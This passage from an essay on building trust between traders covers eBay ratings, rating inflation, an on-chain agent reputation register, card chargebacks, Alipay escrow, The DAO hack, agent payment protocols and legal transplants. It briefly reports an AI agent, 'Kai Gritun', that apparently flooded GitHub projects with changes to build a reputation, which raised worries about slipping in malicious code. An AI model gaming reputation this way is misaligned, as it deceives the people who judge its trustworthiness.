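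Resnick and Zeckhauser show how many bad sales could go unreported. Only 0.3 percent of all sales in their sample got a negative rating, so if one sale in ten disappoints the buyer, just 3 percent of disappointed buyers left one. They calculate that, at that rate, a seller could cheat every second buyer and still collect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative. But only a little over half of satisfied buyers left a rating, so the true figure on these assumptions is nearer 19, which is still alarmingly high.

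People also stayed silent for reasons other than fear. *Engineering cooperation*, by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, cites evidence that people tend not to report mildly bad experiences, possibly because they aren't sure whose fault it was. It also cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found in 2015 that the median eBay trader had 100 percent positive ratings.

Nosko and Tadelis got more information from the same data by treating a missing rating as a bad sign. They divided each seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales. Suppose two sellers each have 100 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 200. Both have ratings that are 99 percent positive, but they score 83 percent and 50 percent on this measure. In an experiment on eBay, Nosko and Tadelis changed some buyers' search results to favour sellers who scored well, and those buyers were more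 likely to return to the site. Disappointed buyers had been quitting eBay without first giving the seller a bad rating.

### How eBay repaired the system

Marketplaces could prevent retaliation by hiding each rating until the other side can no longer react to it, but Bolton and colleagues saw a risk in this design. Traders tended to return ratings, with both sides rating each other in 64 percent of deals, compared with the 49 percent expected if people rated independently. This habit also produced a lot of honest praise. Without it, satisfied traders might stop leaving ratings, and complaints would then be overrepresented.

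Their other proposal kept the old ratings and added new ones that only buyers could give. Sellers would see only the averages of these, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. Bolton and colleagues compared both designs in laboratory markets before eBay changed its system, and found that limiting retaliation could produce more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. eBay introduced the additional ratings in spring 2007. In 2008 it also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings.

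Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the anonymous averages to see how sellers responded to the 2008 change. Sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. This suggests that some of them had been careless because they could get away with it, and could do better when they had to.

Bolton and colleagues call eBay's old rating system the product of an eleven-year evolutionary process, which is fair even though one company wrote all its rules. Omidyar built a usable institution almost at once, but he couldn't have foreseen in 1996 how sellers would use the right to reply. eBay needed years of data to see the problem, and could fix it only because it owned the site and could change the rules for everybody.

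### Why average scores keep rising

Ratings can become less honest over time even when neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. The site already showed both sides' ratings at the same time, so workers couldn't retaliate for a low rating by giving one back. Yet the share of workers getting a perfect five stars rose from 33 percent to 85 percent in six years.

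Scores might have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. From a statistical model of the comments, they estimate that more than half of the rise in scores came from employers lowering their standards. The site had also begun asking employers for a private rating that workers and future employers wouldn't see. Private ratings fell while public ones for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent publicly gave at least four stars.

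Filippas and colleagues think that employers inflate ratings because they don't want to hurt workers, and that this inflation reinforces itself. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does real damage, so a considerate employer gives five. This makes four-star ratings even rarer and more damaging.

The website then created a good test of this explanation. After ten months it began publishing the private ratings, but only as averages over groups of employers, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given them a bad one. If employers had only feared angry workers, publication should have made little difference. Instead the private ratings began rising immediately, with little change in the tone of the written comments. People seem to stop being frank once they know a rating matters to the person they are rating. This is unfortunate, because a rating that doesn't matter can't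 deter anyone. Filippas and colleagues also found rising averages in four other marketplaces.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) estimate in *Learning from Online Ratings* that even biased ratings reveal a seller's type with more than 95 percent likelihood after 25 transactions.

### How much of the trust came from ratings

eBay did little in its early years except keep the records. Resnick and Zeckhauser note that it didn't stand behind its sellers, and Resnick and colleagues add that it imposed no penalty for a bad reputation, apart from pursuing fraud. Buyers could use escrow but seldom did. So the company's power to expel sellers and refund buyers can't explain most of the early trust.

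Ratings don't explain all of it either. The first 10,000 auctions, held before there were any ratings, drew a few dozen complaints, or less than 1 percent. In the 1999 sample, about 0.5 percent of sales got a neutral or negative rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest most early members would have been honest without ratings. The stakes were also low, since the median item in one of the 1999 datasets sold for less than $15. Ratings probably mattered most as the site grew and became more attractive to cheats.

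The postcard experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured the advantage of a famous name over an unknown one on a site where everyone had a rating. Even an unknown seller there had a reputation to build, and nobody knows what buyers would have paid if eBay had abolished ratings. Resnick and Zeckhauser also point out that a rating system could work merely because people believe in it. If cheats expect bad ratings, they may stay away, even if disappointed buyers rarely leave any.

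eBay later took a larger role by refunding buyers and restricting sellers who performed badly. A buyer who expects a refund has less need to study the seller's record. The ratings can still help eBay decide whom to remove, but the company now does much of the enforcement itself. A system for AI agents that copies eBay's ratings but not its power over sellers is therefore likely to work less well.

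### A public register of agents' reputations

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose something close to that in *ERC-8004*. Their standard, dated August 13, 2025, is for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that no single company controls. It sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from its customers, and the last records checks of its work by third parties, who might, for example, rerun the job. The checks are supposed to get stricter as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing an illness.

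The registries went live on January 29, 2026, according to Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*, less than six months after they were proposed. That is very fast, but a launch doesn't mean the registries are routinely used. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page lists payments as outside the standard, so a bad rating doesn't get a customer a refund.

Language-model agents seem to respond to reputation. In 2025 Siyue Ren and colleagues simulated groups of such agents that could rate one another, gossip and cut ties with those they distrusted. Cooperation collapsed without the reputation system and survived with it. This is encouraging, but the simulation used a fixed group of agents. It left out the problems likely to be hardest in a real market, where owners can change their agents and invent customers.

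### When the model changes but the score stays

A human seller with 100 good ratings is much the same person the next day. An agent's owner can replace its language model or change its instructions overnight, while the agent keeps its name and score. If another company supplies the model, the model may change without the owner knowing. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on an Ethereum forum, one programmer objected that a rated agent might not perform the same way after it was sold.

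This is more serious when a score is used as evidence of ability, because that evidence becomes doubtful when the model changes. If a new model were as unproven as a new eBay seller, the 1999 estimates would put the risk of a reported problem at ten times that of a seller with 100 positive ratings. But a score is also valuable to its owner, and the risk of losing it is a reason to behave well whichever model the agent uses, and to test a new model carefully before switching.

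Selling an agent's registration removes this second protection as well. The standard registers each agent as a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat can buy a good record instead of earning one. As with new identities in the previous section, the cheat will do this whenever the record costs less than the cheating brings in.

A marketplace could handle changes to an agent's model or owner by rating each version separately and showing customers when the last change happened. The remote-work site already does something similar by displaying a worker's last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. Agents trade so often that a busy one could rebuild its record within a day of an update, if 25 transactions are enough to judge a seller. This works only for jobs whose quality shows quickly. It could take months to discover that an agent gives bad investment advice.

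### Ratings from customers who don't exist

The quickest way for an agent's owner to get 25 good ratings is to create extra agents, have them buy from the first one and rate it well, and then return the money to them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. If each fake deal costs one cent in fees, a record of 2,000 positive ratings, like Swanson's, costs $20. If that record raises the agent's prices by 8.1 percent and the average order is $20, the owner recovers the cost after 13 real sales.

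The standard's specification, as quoted in RNWY's description of the registries, warns that "Sybil attacks remain possible" even if agents must authorise customers before they can leave ratings. Anyone who asks the registry for a summary has to specify which customers' ratings to include. This is sensible because ratings from known customers are much harder to fake, but somebody has to decide which customers are genuine. Large marketplaces and payment companies are best placed to do so because they can see who is behind each account, so a registry that nobody controls may end up depending on them.

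Real work can build a misleading reputation too. Digital Bytes describes an agent called "Kai Gritun", which the security company Socket reported in February 2026. Within days of joining the software site GitHub, it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, apparently to build a reputation it could use to sell services. Socket worried that an agent could use such trust to slip malicious code into widely used software. Resnick and Zeckhauser raised a similar concern about eBay sellers, who could be honest in small deals and then cheat in a big one. Weighting each rating by the value of the deal, as the remote-work site does, makes this strategy more expensive, but an owner can still fake large deals with their own money.

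### Ratings that disappear

Cheats can also improve their records by removing the bad parts. In a model by the economist Harry Pei, which Hadfield and Koh cite, players meet at random and can erase entries from their own records. Those who live long enough almost always cheat.

In the earlier models, by contrast, a longer future made people more honest. The intuition behind Pei's result is that a reputation deters cheating only if it can get worse. A trader who already has an excellent record can cheat, erase the entry and be back where he was. Until his record is that good, he may have a reason to be honest, because good entries still improve it. But a long-lived trader can spend most of his life with a record that is already good enough. In Pei's model some cooperation is possible when lives are of medium length, so a longer future can reduce it. This is a problem for agents, which could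 trade for years and make thousands of deals a day.

An agent can't delete a rating that a customer has written to a blockchain, but according to RNWY, the standard lets customers revoke their own ratings. An agent that can pay or threaten a customer into doing so can still get a rating erased, much as eBay's sellers could after 2004. Customers may also have honest reasons to revoke a rating, for example if the agent has put things right. The register could therefore allow it but show how many ratings each agent's customers have revoked. That still wouldn't catch an agent that pays unhappy customers before they write anything.

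## Payment guarantees, from card networks to agent payment protocols

When eBay began refunding buyers, it became a guarantor, a third party that covers the loss if a trader cheats. In the earlier trading game, a victim lost β = 1.5, so an honest trader would deal with a stranger only if the stranger was at least 60 percent likely to be honest. If a guarantor refunds most of the loss and β falls to 0.1, that threshold drops to about 9 percent.

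The buyer still has to trust the guarantor, but only that one firm instead of thousands. A thousand buyers and a thousand sellers make a million possible pairs, while a guarantor needs only 2,000 contracts to cover them all. The guarantor also has to recover what it pays out from the cheats, or the losses will bankrupt it.

### A jacket that never arrives

Suppose a shopper pays $200 by credit card for a jacket from an unfamiliar online shop. The payment involves the bank that issued her card (the issuer), the shop's bank (the acquirer), and a network such as Visa, whose rules both banks have agreed to follow.

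1. The shop requests approval. The issuer checks that the card is valid and that the shopper has enough credit.
2. Within a few days, the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the shop. If the fees come to 2.5 percent, the shop gets $195. The shopper hasn't paid yet, so her bank is lending her the money.
3. The jacket doesn't arrive and the shop ignores her emails. She complains to the issuer, which usually credits her account while it investigates.
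4. The issuer files a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the network's rules. The acquirer returns the $200 and takes it from the shop, usually with an extra fee.
5. The shop can accept this or send evidence, such as a courier's delivery record. The issuer then drops the claim or pursues it.
6. If the banks still disagree, either can ask the network to decide. The loser pays the network's fee for the decision.

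The shop receives the money within days and then has to give it back; no neutral party holds it during the dispute. If the shop has gone bankrupt by then, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers check new shops and often hold back part of a risky shop's income. Mastercard also runs a shared list of shops whose accounts acquirers have closed, for example because of too many chargebacks. A shop can stay on the list for five years and may struggle to find another acquirer. This is a multilateral reputation system much like the one Greif describes among the Maghribi traders, except that banks run it and shoppers don't need to check it.

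The issuer makes the first decision, and the shopper is its customer. Some shoppers take advantage of this by falsely claiming that a parcel never came. On a small order, a shop may give in because fighting the claim would cost more than the goods. When someone buys online with a stolen card number, the shop normally bears the loss unless the issuer verified the buyer, for instance by sending a code to her phone.

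### How the card rules developed

On September 18, 1958, Bank of America mailed its new BankAmericard to 60,000 residents of Fresno, California, who hadn't asked for it. More than 300 local merchants had already agreed to accept the card, according to Banker & Tradesman. The mailing solved the problem that shops and customers each want a card only if the other already uses it. The Business Journal reports that within 13 months, 2 million cards were in circulation in California and more than 20,000 merchants accepted them.

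The bank had planned much less carefully for customers who didn't pay. Joe Williams, the executive in charge, had set up no collections or fraud department. More than 20 percent of accounts fell behind on payments, according to a16z (2019), and criminals soon learned to copy the cards. By the time Williams resigned, about a year and a half after the launch, the bank had lost $8.8 million, or nearly $20 million including marketing and overheads, which is about $10 per card. The program made a profit of $179,000 by 1961 and $12.7 million by 1968, but a smaller bank might not have survived that long. *The Dawn of the Plastic Jungle*, a history of early bank cards, notes that other pioneering American schemes also had too little business, late payments and fraud.

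More problems appeared when Bank of America began licensing the card to other banks in 1966. A customer of one bank could now shop at a merchant who belonged to another, but the banks had only loose rules for passing paper sales slips to each other and settling what they owed. Slips piled up and fraud grew. In 1968 the licensees set up a committee under Dee Hock, a banker from Seattle. Two years later, Bank of America gave up control of the US system to a new company owned by the member banks, which could set binding rules for all of them. The company took the name Visa in 1976.

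Congress repaired other parts.

| Part of the system | Date | Planned or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mailing, revolving credit, merchant fees | 1958 | planned by Bank of America |
| Departments for fraud and unpaid debts | after the first losses | repair by Bank of America |
| Joint ownership and common rules | 1970 | repair by the licensed banks |
| Ban on unrequested cards, and a $50 limit on what a cardholder owes after unauthorised use | 1970 | repair by Congress |
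| Legal right to dispute a bill for goods that never came | 1974 | repair by Congress |
| Separate protection for debit cards and other electronic transfers | 1978 | repair by Congress |

Most of the jacket buyer's protection comes from the repairs. Small American banks began trying out cards in about 1950, and it took roughly 25 years to develop a card that people used routinely and that gave them a legal right to dispute a purchase. The 1970 reorganisation is still a good example of deliberate design, but it worked partly because the banks had four years of shared experience of what went wrong and each was losing money under the old rules.

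### Alipay's escrow

Taobao, an online marketplace that Alibaba opened in China in 2003, couldn't rely on credit cards because few Chinese shoppers had them. That October it introduced an escrow service called Alipay. The buyer paid Alipay, Alipay told the seller to ship, and the seller received the money once the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived. At first, staff matched bank transfers with orders by hand.

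A card refund reduces the victim's loss, while escrow reduces the seller's gain from cheating. But escrow gives the buyer a way to cheat, by taking the goods and never confirming receipt. Alipay therefore released the money automatically after a set time unless the buyer objected. If the buyer objected, somebody at the company had to look at the evidence, so escrow still required a person to judge disputes.

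Alipay became a separate company in late 2004 and promised in 2005 to compensate users in full for fraud losses. By then Taobao's customers were using it routinely, about two years after the first sale and seven or eight years after the American online escrow firms of the late 1990s appeared. Those firms had offered much the same service to eBay users, who seldom used it. Taobao made escrow a normal part of buying, charged little or nothing for it, and had customers with no better way to pay a stranger. China's central bank didn't license the company until 2011, so in this case the law came after the institution was already working.

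### When code was supposed to be the judge

In 2016 some programmers set up The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that was meant to work without a judge. It consisted of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money according to fixed rules. More than 18,000 investors put in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. Investors were to vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed could take their share into a new fund.

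The function that let people leave had a mistake in it. In simplified form, it did three things:

1. It looked up the member's share, say 100 ether.
2. It paid out the 100 ether.
3. It set the member's share to zero.

An attacker enrolled a program as a member of the fund. When the payment in step 2 arrived, the program immediately sent another request to leave. The contract hadn't reached step 3, so its records still showed 100 ether and it paid another 100. Twenty rounds of this would turn a share of 100 into 2,000. Swapping steps 2 and 3 prevents the attack, and developers had written a fix a few days before, but nobody could change the running contract.

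The attack began on June 17, 2016, less than two months after the fund opened. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published the same day, noted that this type of flaw was already well known. The blog had earlier called for a halt to The DAO. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, but had to move it into a new fund and wait several weeks before spending it. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw on June 21 to take another 8.1 million ether before anyone else could steal it.

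Ethereum's users then had to decide what to do about the rest. One plan was for miners, who run the computers that record transactions, to refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money. They dropped it after researchers found that it would expose the network to a flood of junk transactions that used up computing power. The other plan was a "hard fork", a new version of the software that changed where the ledger recorded the money. Jeffrey Wilcke, one of Ethereum's lead developers, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make that decision. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87 percent supported the fork in an online poll, with votes weighted by how much ether each voter held. The voters held only a small part of all ether.

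The fork happened on July 20. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether into a contract that let investors withdraw their money, and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it. The rescuers already held about two-thirds of that ether, although Fortune (2016) described it all as coming out of the hackers' accounts. A minority rejected the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic. They had a point, since the system's attraction was that nobody could reverse a completed payment.

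The code had run exactly as written. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker even argued that taking the money was legitimate because the contract allowed it. People could call it theft only by considering what the investors had meant to agree to, which a program can't do unless someone has written the intention down. The DAO had no procedure for such a case, so its users had to improvise one in five weeks. They probably succeeded only because the fund held about 14 percent of all ether. Nobody would rewrite a shared ledger to settle a dispute over an ordinary purchase.

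Later projects were more careful. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) looks at two investment groups, MetaCartel Ventures and The LAO, that registered as companies in Delaware. Both use smart contracts, ask members to accept the results, and have their own dispute procedures. Hinkes doubts that any wording or code can rule out a lawsuit under present law, but thinks such agreements can make lawsuits rare, which is a more modest and realistic aim than replacing courts.

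### An agent buys two tickets

The newer payment protocols for AI agents mostly use code to check permission, and leave judgment to someone else. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025, with support from more than 60 firms. Suppose a fan asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for $200 at most. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

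1. **Permission.** The agent drafts two "open mandates". One says what it may buy and the other what it may pay. The fan reads and signs them on a screen that no language model controls. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. **The agent's credential.** The mandates include the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check its signature. Someone who steals the mandates can't use them without the matching secret key.
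3. **The offer.** The ticket seller sends a signed checkout with the seats and the price. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that exact checkout. They contain a fingerprint of it, so any later change to the seats or price would show.
4. **The payment check.** The company that holds the fan's card details compares the payment with the fan's limits. If it fits, the company gives the agent a payment credential for this purchase.
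5. **The merchant's check.** The seller compares the checkout with what the fan allowed, and must refuse the order if anything doesn't match.
6. **Settlement.** The seller's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout and collects the money. The agent gets signed receipts. If the fan used a card, the banks then pay each other as they did for the jacket.
7. **Dispute.** Anyone investigating can put the mandates and receipts together to see what each party approved.

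If the fan is present, he approves the final checkout himself and the agent doesn't need to sign for him.

The design treats the agent as a possible attacker, which is sensible because language models make mistakes and people can trick them. Ordinary software does all the checking. But the design still relies on the agent not to use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless the first one was rejected. A ticket seller can't see whether the agent has also bought tickets elsewhere. The company in step 4 is in the best position to catch a second purchase, because it should see every payment.

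The checks also cover only the conditions the buyer wrote down. If the fan wanted a Saturday ticket but didn't write "Saturday" as a condition, the seller's software would not reject a Sunday ticket. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives a similar example of an agent that books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date without exceeding its budget. A condition has to be something a program can evaluate, so someone would have to turn "good seats" into row numbers.

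For step 7, the specification explains how to verify the documents but leaves the rest of dispute resolution out of scope. A network could use the documents to show that the fan never allowed more than $200, but it would still need a rule for the Sunday ticket.

### Who pays for the wrong purchase

Three other protocols do somewhat different jobs. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent complete a shop's checkout with a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests so a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Coinbase's x402 handles direct payments for things like data. A website replies to the agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a transfer, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Once a blockchain has recorded the payment, the website sends the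 data.

| Protocol | What it adds | Who is liable if the agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | signed proof of what the user allowed | left to the rules of the payment method |
| OpenAI and Stripe | a limited payment token | the shop remains the seller and handles refunds; card rules apply |
| Visa | proof of which agent is shopping | Visa's ordinary dispute rules |
| x402 | fast, final payment | the buyer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

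An earlier version of AP2 went further. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes an illustrative table that assigned liability for several kinds of failure and distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from those the user hadn't. The aim was to make the AI agent bear a loss only if an important decision of its own turned out to be wrong. That principle is reasonable, but an illustrative table in a technical document doesn't bind any bank.

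Under card rules, it is unclear who should bear the loss for the wrong ticket. Unlike in the case of the missing jacket, the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. If the bank treats the order as the user's own, the user has to keep the ticket or ask for a refund. If it treats the order as unauthorised, the seller will often bear the loss despite having done nothing wrong. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade group, expects agents' mistakes and buyers' regrets to lead to many more chargebacks. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, told Payments Dive that the rules were "not fully formed yet".

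US law could support either reading. A customer who gives another person access to a bank account is generally responsible for the transfers that person makes until he tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Liability for credit card charges depends on whether the person using the card had authority, or appeared to. If the same reasoning applies to software, a customer who connects an agent to his account may have to pay for its mistakes. Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for banks, warns that agents could instead greatly increase banks' liability under the 1978 law on electronic transfers. The card networks also promise customers more protection than the law requires, but they wrote those promises with theft in mind, not mistakes by a customer's own agent.

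A third possibility is to make the agent's provider pay. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions. This seems the best rule for clear cases, because the provider knows how often its agents make mistakes and can reduce them, while a ticket seller can't. It could also be affordable. If the average order is $200, one order in 200 goes wrong, and none of the goods can be returned, covering every loss would cost $1 an order.

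But the rule also invites false claims. A fan who changes his mind about a concert could say that his agent misunderstood him. Signed mandates help by showing what he allowed, though they help less with the Sunday ticket, where the agent stayed within the written limits. A provider could offer to cover a few such mistakes per customer each year, as some shops do with returns, but no protocol can determine afterwards what a customer intended.

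x402 avoids all these rules by making payment final. That suits very small purchases. On a one-cent payment, the fixed fee for a typical card transaction would be many times the price, and a chargeback would be absurd. A buyer who gets bad data for a cent can go elsewhere. But an agent could make 10,000 such purchases in an hour and lose $100 before anyone noticed.

Agents may also choose such payments for larger orders because they are cheaper. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reproduces remarks from June 2026 in which Congressman Bill Foster suggested that the choice of payment system could become a side issue between two agents. An agent told only to find the lowest price might give up its owner's right to a chargeback to save 2 percent. Users who know about this risk can prevent it by restricting the agent to cards.

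### Drafts and working systems in late 2026

Standards bodies are still working on the technical side. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in securely, announced two working groups on agents, according to PPC Land. Google donated AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related way to record what a user authorised. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, so the companies whose dispute rules matter most are at least involved.

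EMVCo, which manages the standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that shops, banks and networks don't routinely tell each other what a customer authorised an agent to do, a gap the framework addresses. A bank that can see only the amount and the shop's name can't judge whether an agent broke its instructions.

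*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to check who is behind an agent. A shared check would be useful because the protocols may never merge. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, since probably none will. Card networks had the same problem in the 1960s, when every bank had its own card, and solved it by setting common rules between banks rather than relying on a single bank.

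Several services are already running. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents pay by card, and that Robinhood, an investment company, launched a credit card for agents in May. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Umoh that part of the answer to a rogue agent is to let a person say no. That works well when purchases are few, but it removes most of the benefit of an agent meant to buy tickets while its owner is asleep.

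These services can start quickly because they rely on the existing chargeback system. Banks have used it for decades to handle ordinary mistakes and fraud, and it can handle a missing parcel as easily when an agent placed the order as when a person did. The new mandates have no such record. Version 0.2 of AP2 is a published specification and EMVCo's framework is a draft, but no bank or network appears to have published results from deciding real disputes with either. Designers have spent the roughly fifteen months since AP2's announcement on proof of permission. They have barely begun the harder rules about mistakes, and the history of the BankAmericard suggests that many of those rules will come after the first large losses.

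### When agents hire other agents

AP2 does not currently cover one agent delegating to another. An agent with a large task may hire several others, and the group could overspend even if each agent stays within its own limit. For example, if a user allows $500 and the agent gives three helpers limits of $200 each, together they can spend $600.

Researchers have proposed formal contracts to prevent this. The basic idea is old, since computer scientists have had programs award each other tasks by "contract" since about 1980. The newer versions add limits on money, time and computing power, along with a test for when the work is finished. For money, the rule is

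s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is the whole budget, s is what the agent and its helpers have already spent, and each b is what one helper may still spend. If the agent has spent $100 of its $500, it can give its helpers at most $400 between them. A helper that finishes early gives back what it didn't use. Software can enforce this exactly, as long as every payment goes through it.

A budget limits the damage, but a helper might still spend its full $200 and deliver a useless market report. A central point of *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft proposal for handling disputes between agents, is that a valid cryptographic record of a deal doesn't mean that anyone fulfilled the contract. The draft has one author and no official standing, but the point is right. The DAO's investors learned the same lesson with much more money at stake.

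The hiring agent can reduce the risk by paying in stages. If it divides the $200 report into ten parts and pays $20 as it accepts each one, a helper that sends worthless work can take only $20 and loses the chance to earn the rest. Paying in stages requires more checking, and it doesn't deter cheating on the last part, when the helper again has only its deposit or reputation to lose.

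## Legal systems introduced by decree

If an agent pays $200 for a worthless market report, its owner may want to sue, and the court will need law that covers the deal. States that needed commercial law quickly have often adopted another country's law instead of developing their own, which is called a legal transplant. A parliament can adopt a transplant in an afternoon, but getting people to use it takes longer.

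*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) describes three waves of legal transplants. European empires spread French and English law, newly independent states borrowed again after the Second World War, and formerly communist countries rebuilt their legal systems on Western models after the late 1980s. Some of these laws came into routine use, while others had little effect in practice.

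### Why a written rule can fail

The economist Gérard Roland argues that a government can change a law overnight, but the law works only if people accept it and expect others to act on it. Roland (2004) ranks institutions by how fast they can change. Electoral rules can change quickly, legal systems more slowly, and social norms more slowly still because nobody has the authority to change them by decision. North similarly expected little from sudden reforms, arguing that norms give formal rules their legitimacy.

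A small example shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose a new statute lets traders enforce written contracts in court. A contract costs a trader 2 to draw up and is worth 10 if the judge applies the statute properly and nothing if he doesn't. Judges learn from the cases they hear, so suppose the chance that a judge applies the statute properly equals the share of traders who use it.

If 10 percent of traders use a new statute, a contract under it brings in 1 on average and costs 2, so traders give up on the statute and judges never learn to apply it. If 30 percent use it, a contract brings in 3, so more traders join and the judges improve. The same statute can therefore fail or succeed depending on whether more than 20 percent of traders use it initially. A government can help by training judges first, which makes good decisions more likely from the start. It can also make the new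 rule compulsory, as European regulators did with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).

Training matters because judges can't decide every case from the words of a rule alone. Berkowitz and colleagues give the example of a law against stealing. A judge must decide whether it covers someone who overgrazes shared land or picks up an object that seems abandoned. Judges answer such questions by considering what the rule is for, which a judge who has only a translated text may not know. Businesses can also adopt a legal form in name only. After China introduced the limited liability company in the early twentieth century, many firms used the label but remained unincorporated family businesses.

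Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2008), in *Institutional Stickiness and the New Development Economics*, call a new institution's ability to take hold its "stickiness". They expect local customs to stick best, rules made by a country's own government to come next, and rules brought in by foreigners to stick worst. The reason is *mētis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Their "regression theorem" is

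Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁),

where S is stickiness and t is the period. How well an institution sticks today depends on how well it stuck before, and so on back to its origin. They conclude that reformers shouldn't attempt a change unless they can trace it back to a local custom.

One example comes from Bali, where water temples had long set the irrigation schedule for rice farmers. In the 1960s and 1970s the government encouraged farmers to ignore the schedule and plant new kinds of rice continuously. Harvests rose at first, but then water ran short and pests spread. The government was Indonesian, so reformers can misunderstand how a custom works even in their own country.

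The theorem is too vague to predict much, because f could be almost any function. It is also hard to tell whether a reform fits local practice before seeing whether it works. Boettke and colleagues report that the Americans drafted Japan's postwar constitution in ten days, which should have made it likely to fail. They attribute its success to a Japanese translation that left room for older values, and to the Americans' decision to keep the emperor and the parliament. That is plausible, but someone could find a similar link to the past in almost any successful reform.

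Boettke and colleagues have stronger evidence that money isn't enough to build lasting institutions. In the first two years after its war, Bosnia received about $1,400 in aid per person, compared with about $100 in postwar Japan, and still didn't develop institutions that could survive without outside support. They also accept that sticky institutions can be bad. The Soviet Union imposed institutions on Eastern Europe by force, and these stuck but harmed the region's economies.

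### A comparison of 49 countries

Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether the way a country got its law affects how well the law works. Of the 49 countries in their study, ten developed their formal law mainly at home, including England, France and the United States. The other 39 imported it, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They called an importer "receptive" if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven of the 39 importers met this standard.

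Colombia was one of the 28. It copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and dropped the rule that corporations needed state approval, apparently without considering the effects. When it amended the code at the end of the century, it restored the rule, just after most other countries had relaxed theirs. Australia counted as receptive because its British settlers already knew English law when they arrived.

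The study rates each country's legal institutions from 0 to 10 on five points, using surveys from 1980 to 1995, and combines the ratings into one measure:

legality = 0.381 × efficient courts + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

A country with full marks would score 21.9.

| Characteristic of the country | Estimated effect on its score |
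|---|---|
| Unreceptive importer | −3.0 |
| Law from the French family | −2.1 |
| Member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | +4.3 |

Receptive importers did about as well as the countries that had developed their own law. This result matters most to anyone hoping to build institutions quickly, because it suggests that borrowed law can work just as well. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that if Colombia had been receptive, its income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400. They warn reformers not to expect this gain immediately, because it comes entirely through better legal institutions.

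The researchers had to judge which countries were receptive, and they already knew how well each country had turned out, which could have biased their judgments. To address this, they reclassified the most doubtful cases, such as Mexico and Spain, and the result hardly changed. Ratings from 1997–98 also gave similar results.

A more serious problem is that receptive countries were also mostly rich. Only four of the 28 unreceptive importers belonged to the OECD, while all but three of the other 21 countries did. The study controls for OECD membership, so its estimate depends heavily on those seven exceptions. Settlers in Australia and Canada brought skills and money along with English law, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the law. It is good evidence that adapted or familiar law tends to go with better courts, but its figure for Colombia is too uncertain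 to take literally.

### Germany under French occupation

Occupied countries provide a better test, because they don't choose their new laws. After 1792 French armies took control of parts of western and northwestern Germany. The French imposed a civil code that made people equal before the law. They also abolished the guilds and began to dismantle feudal landholding. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) argues that France picked these areas for military and ideological reasons, not because it expected them to grow. If so, later differences between occupied and unoccupied areas could show what the reforms did.

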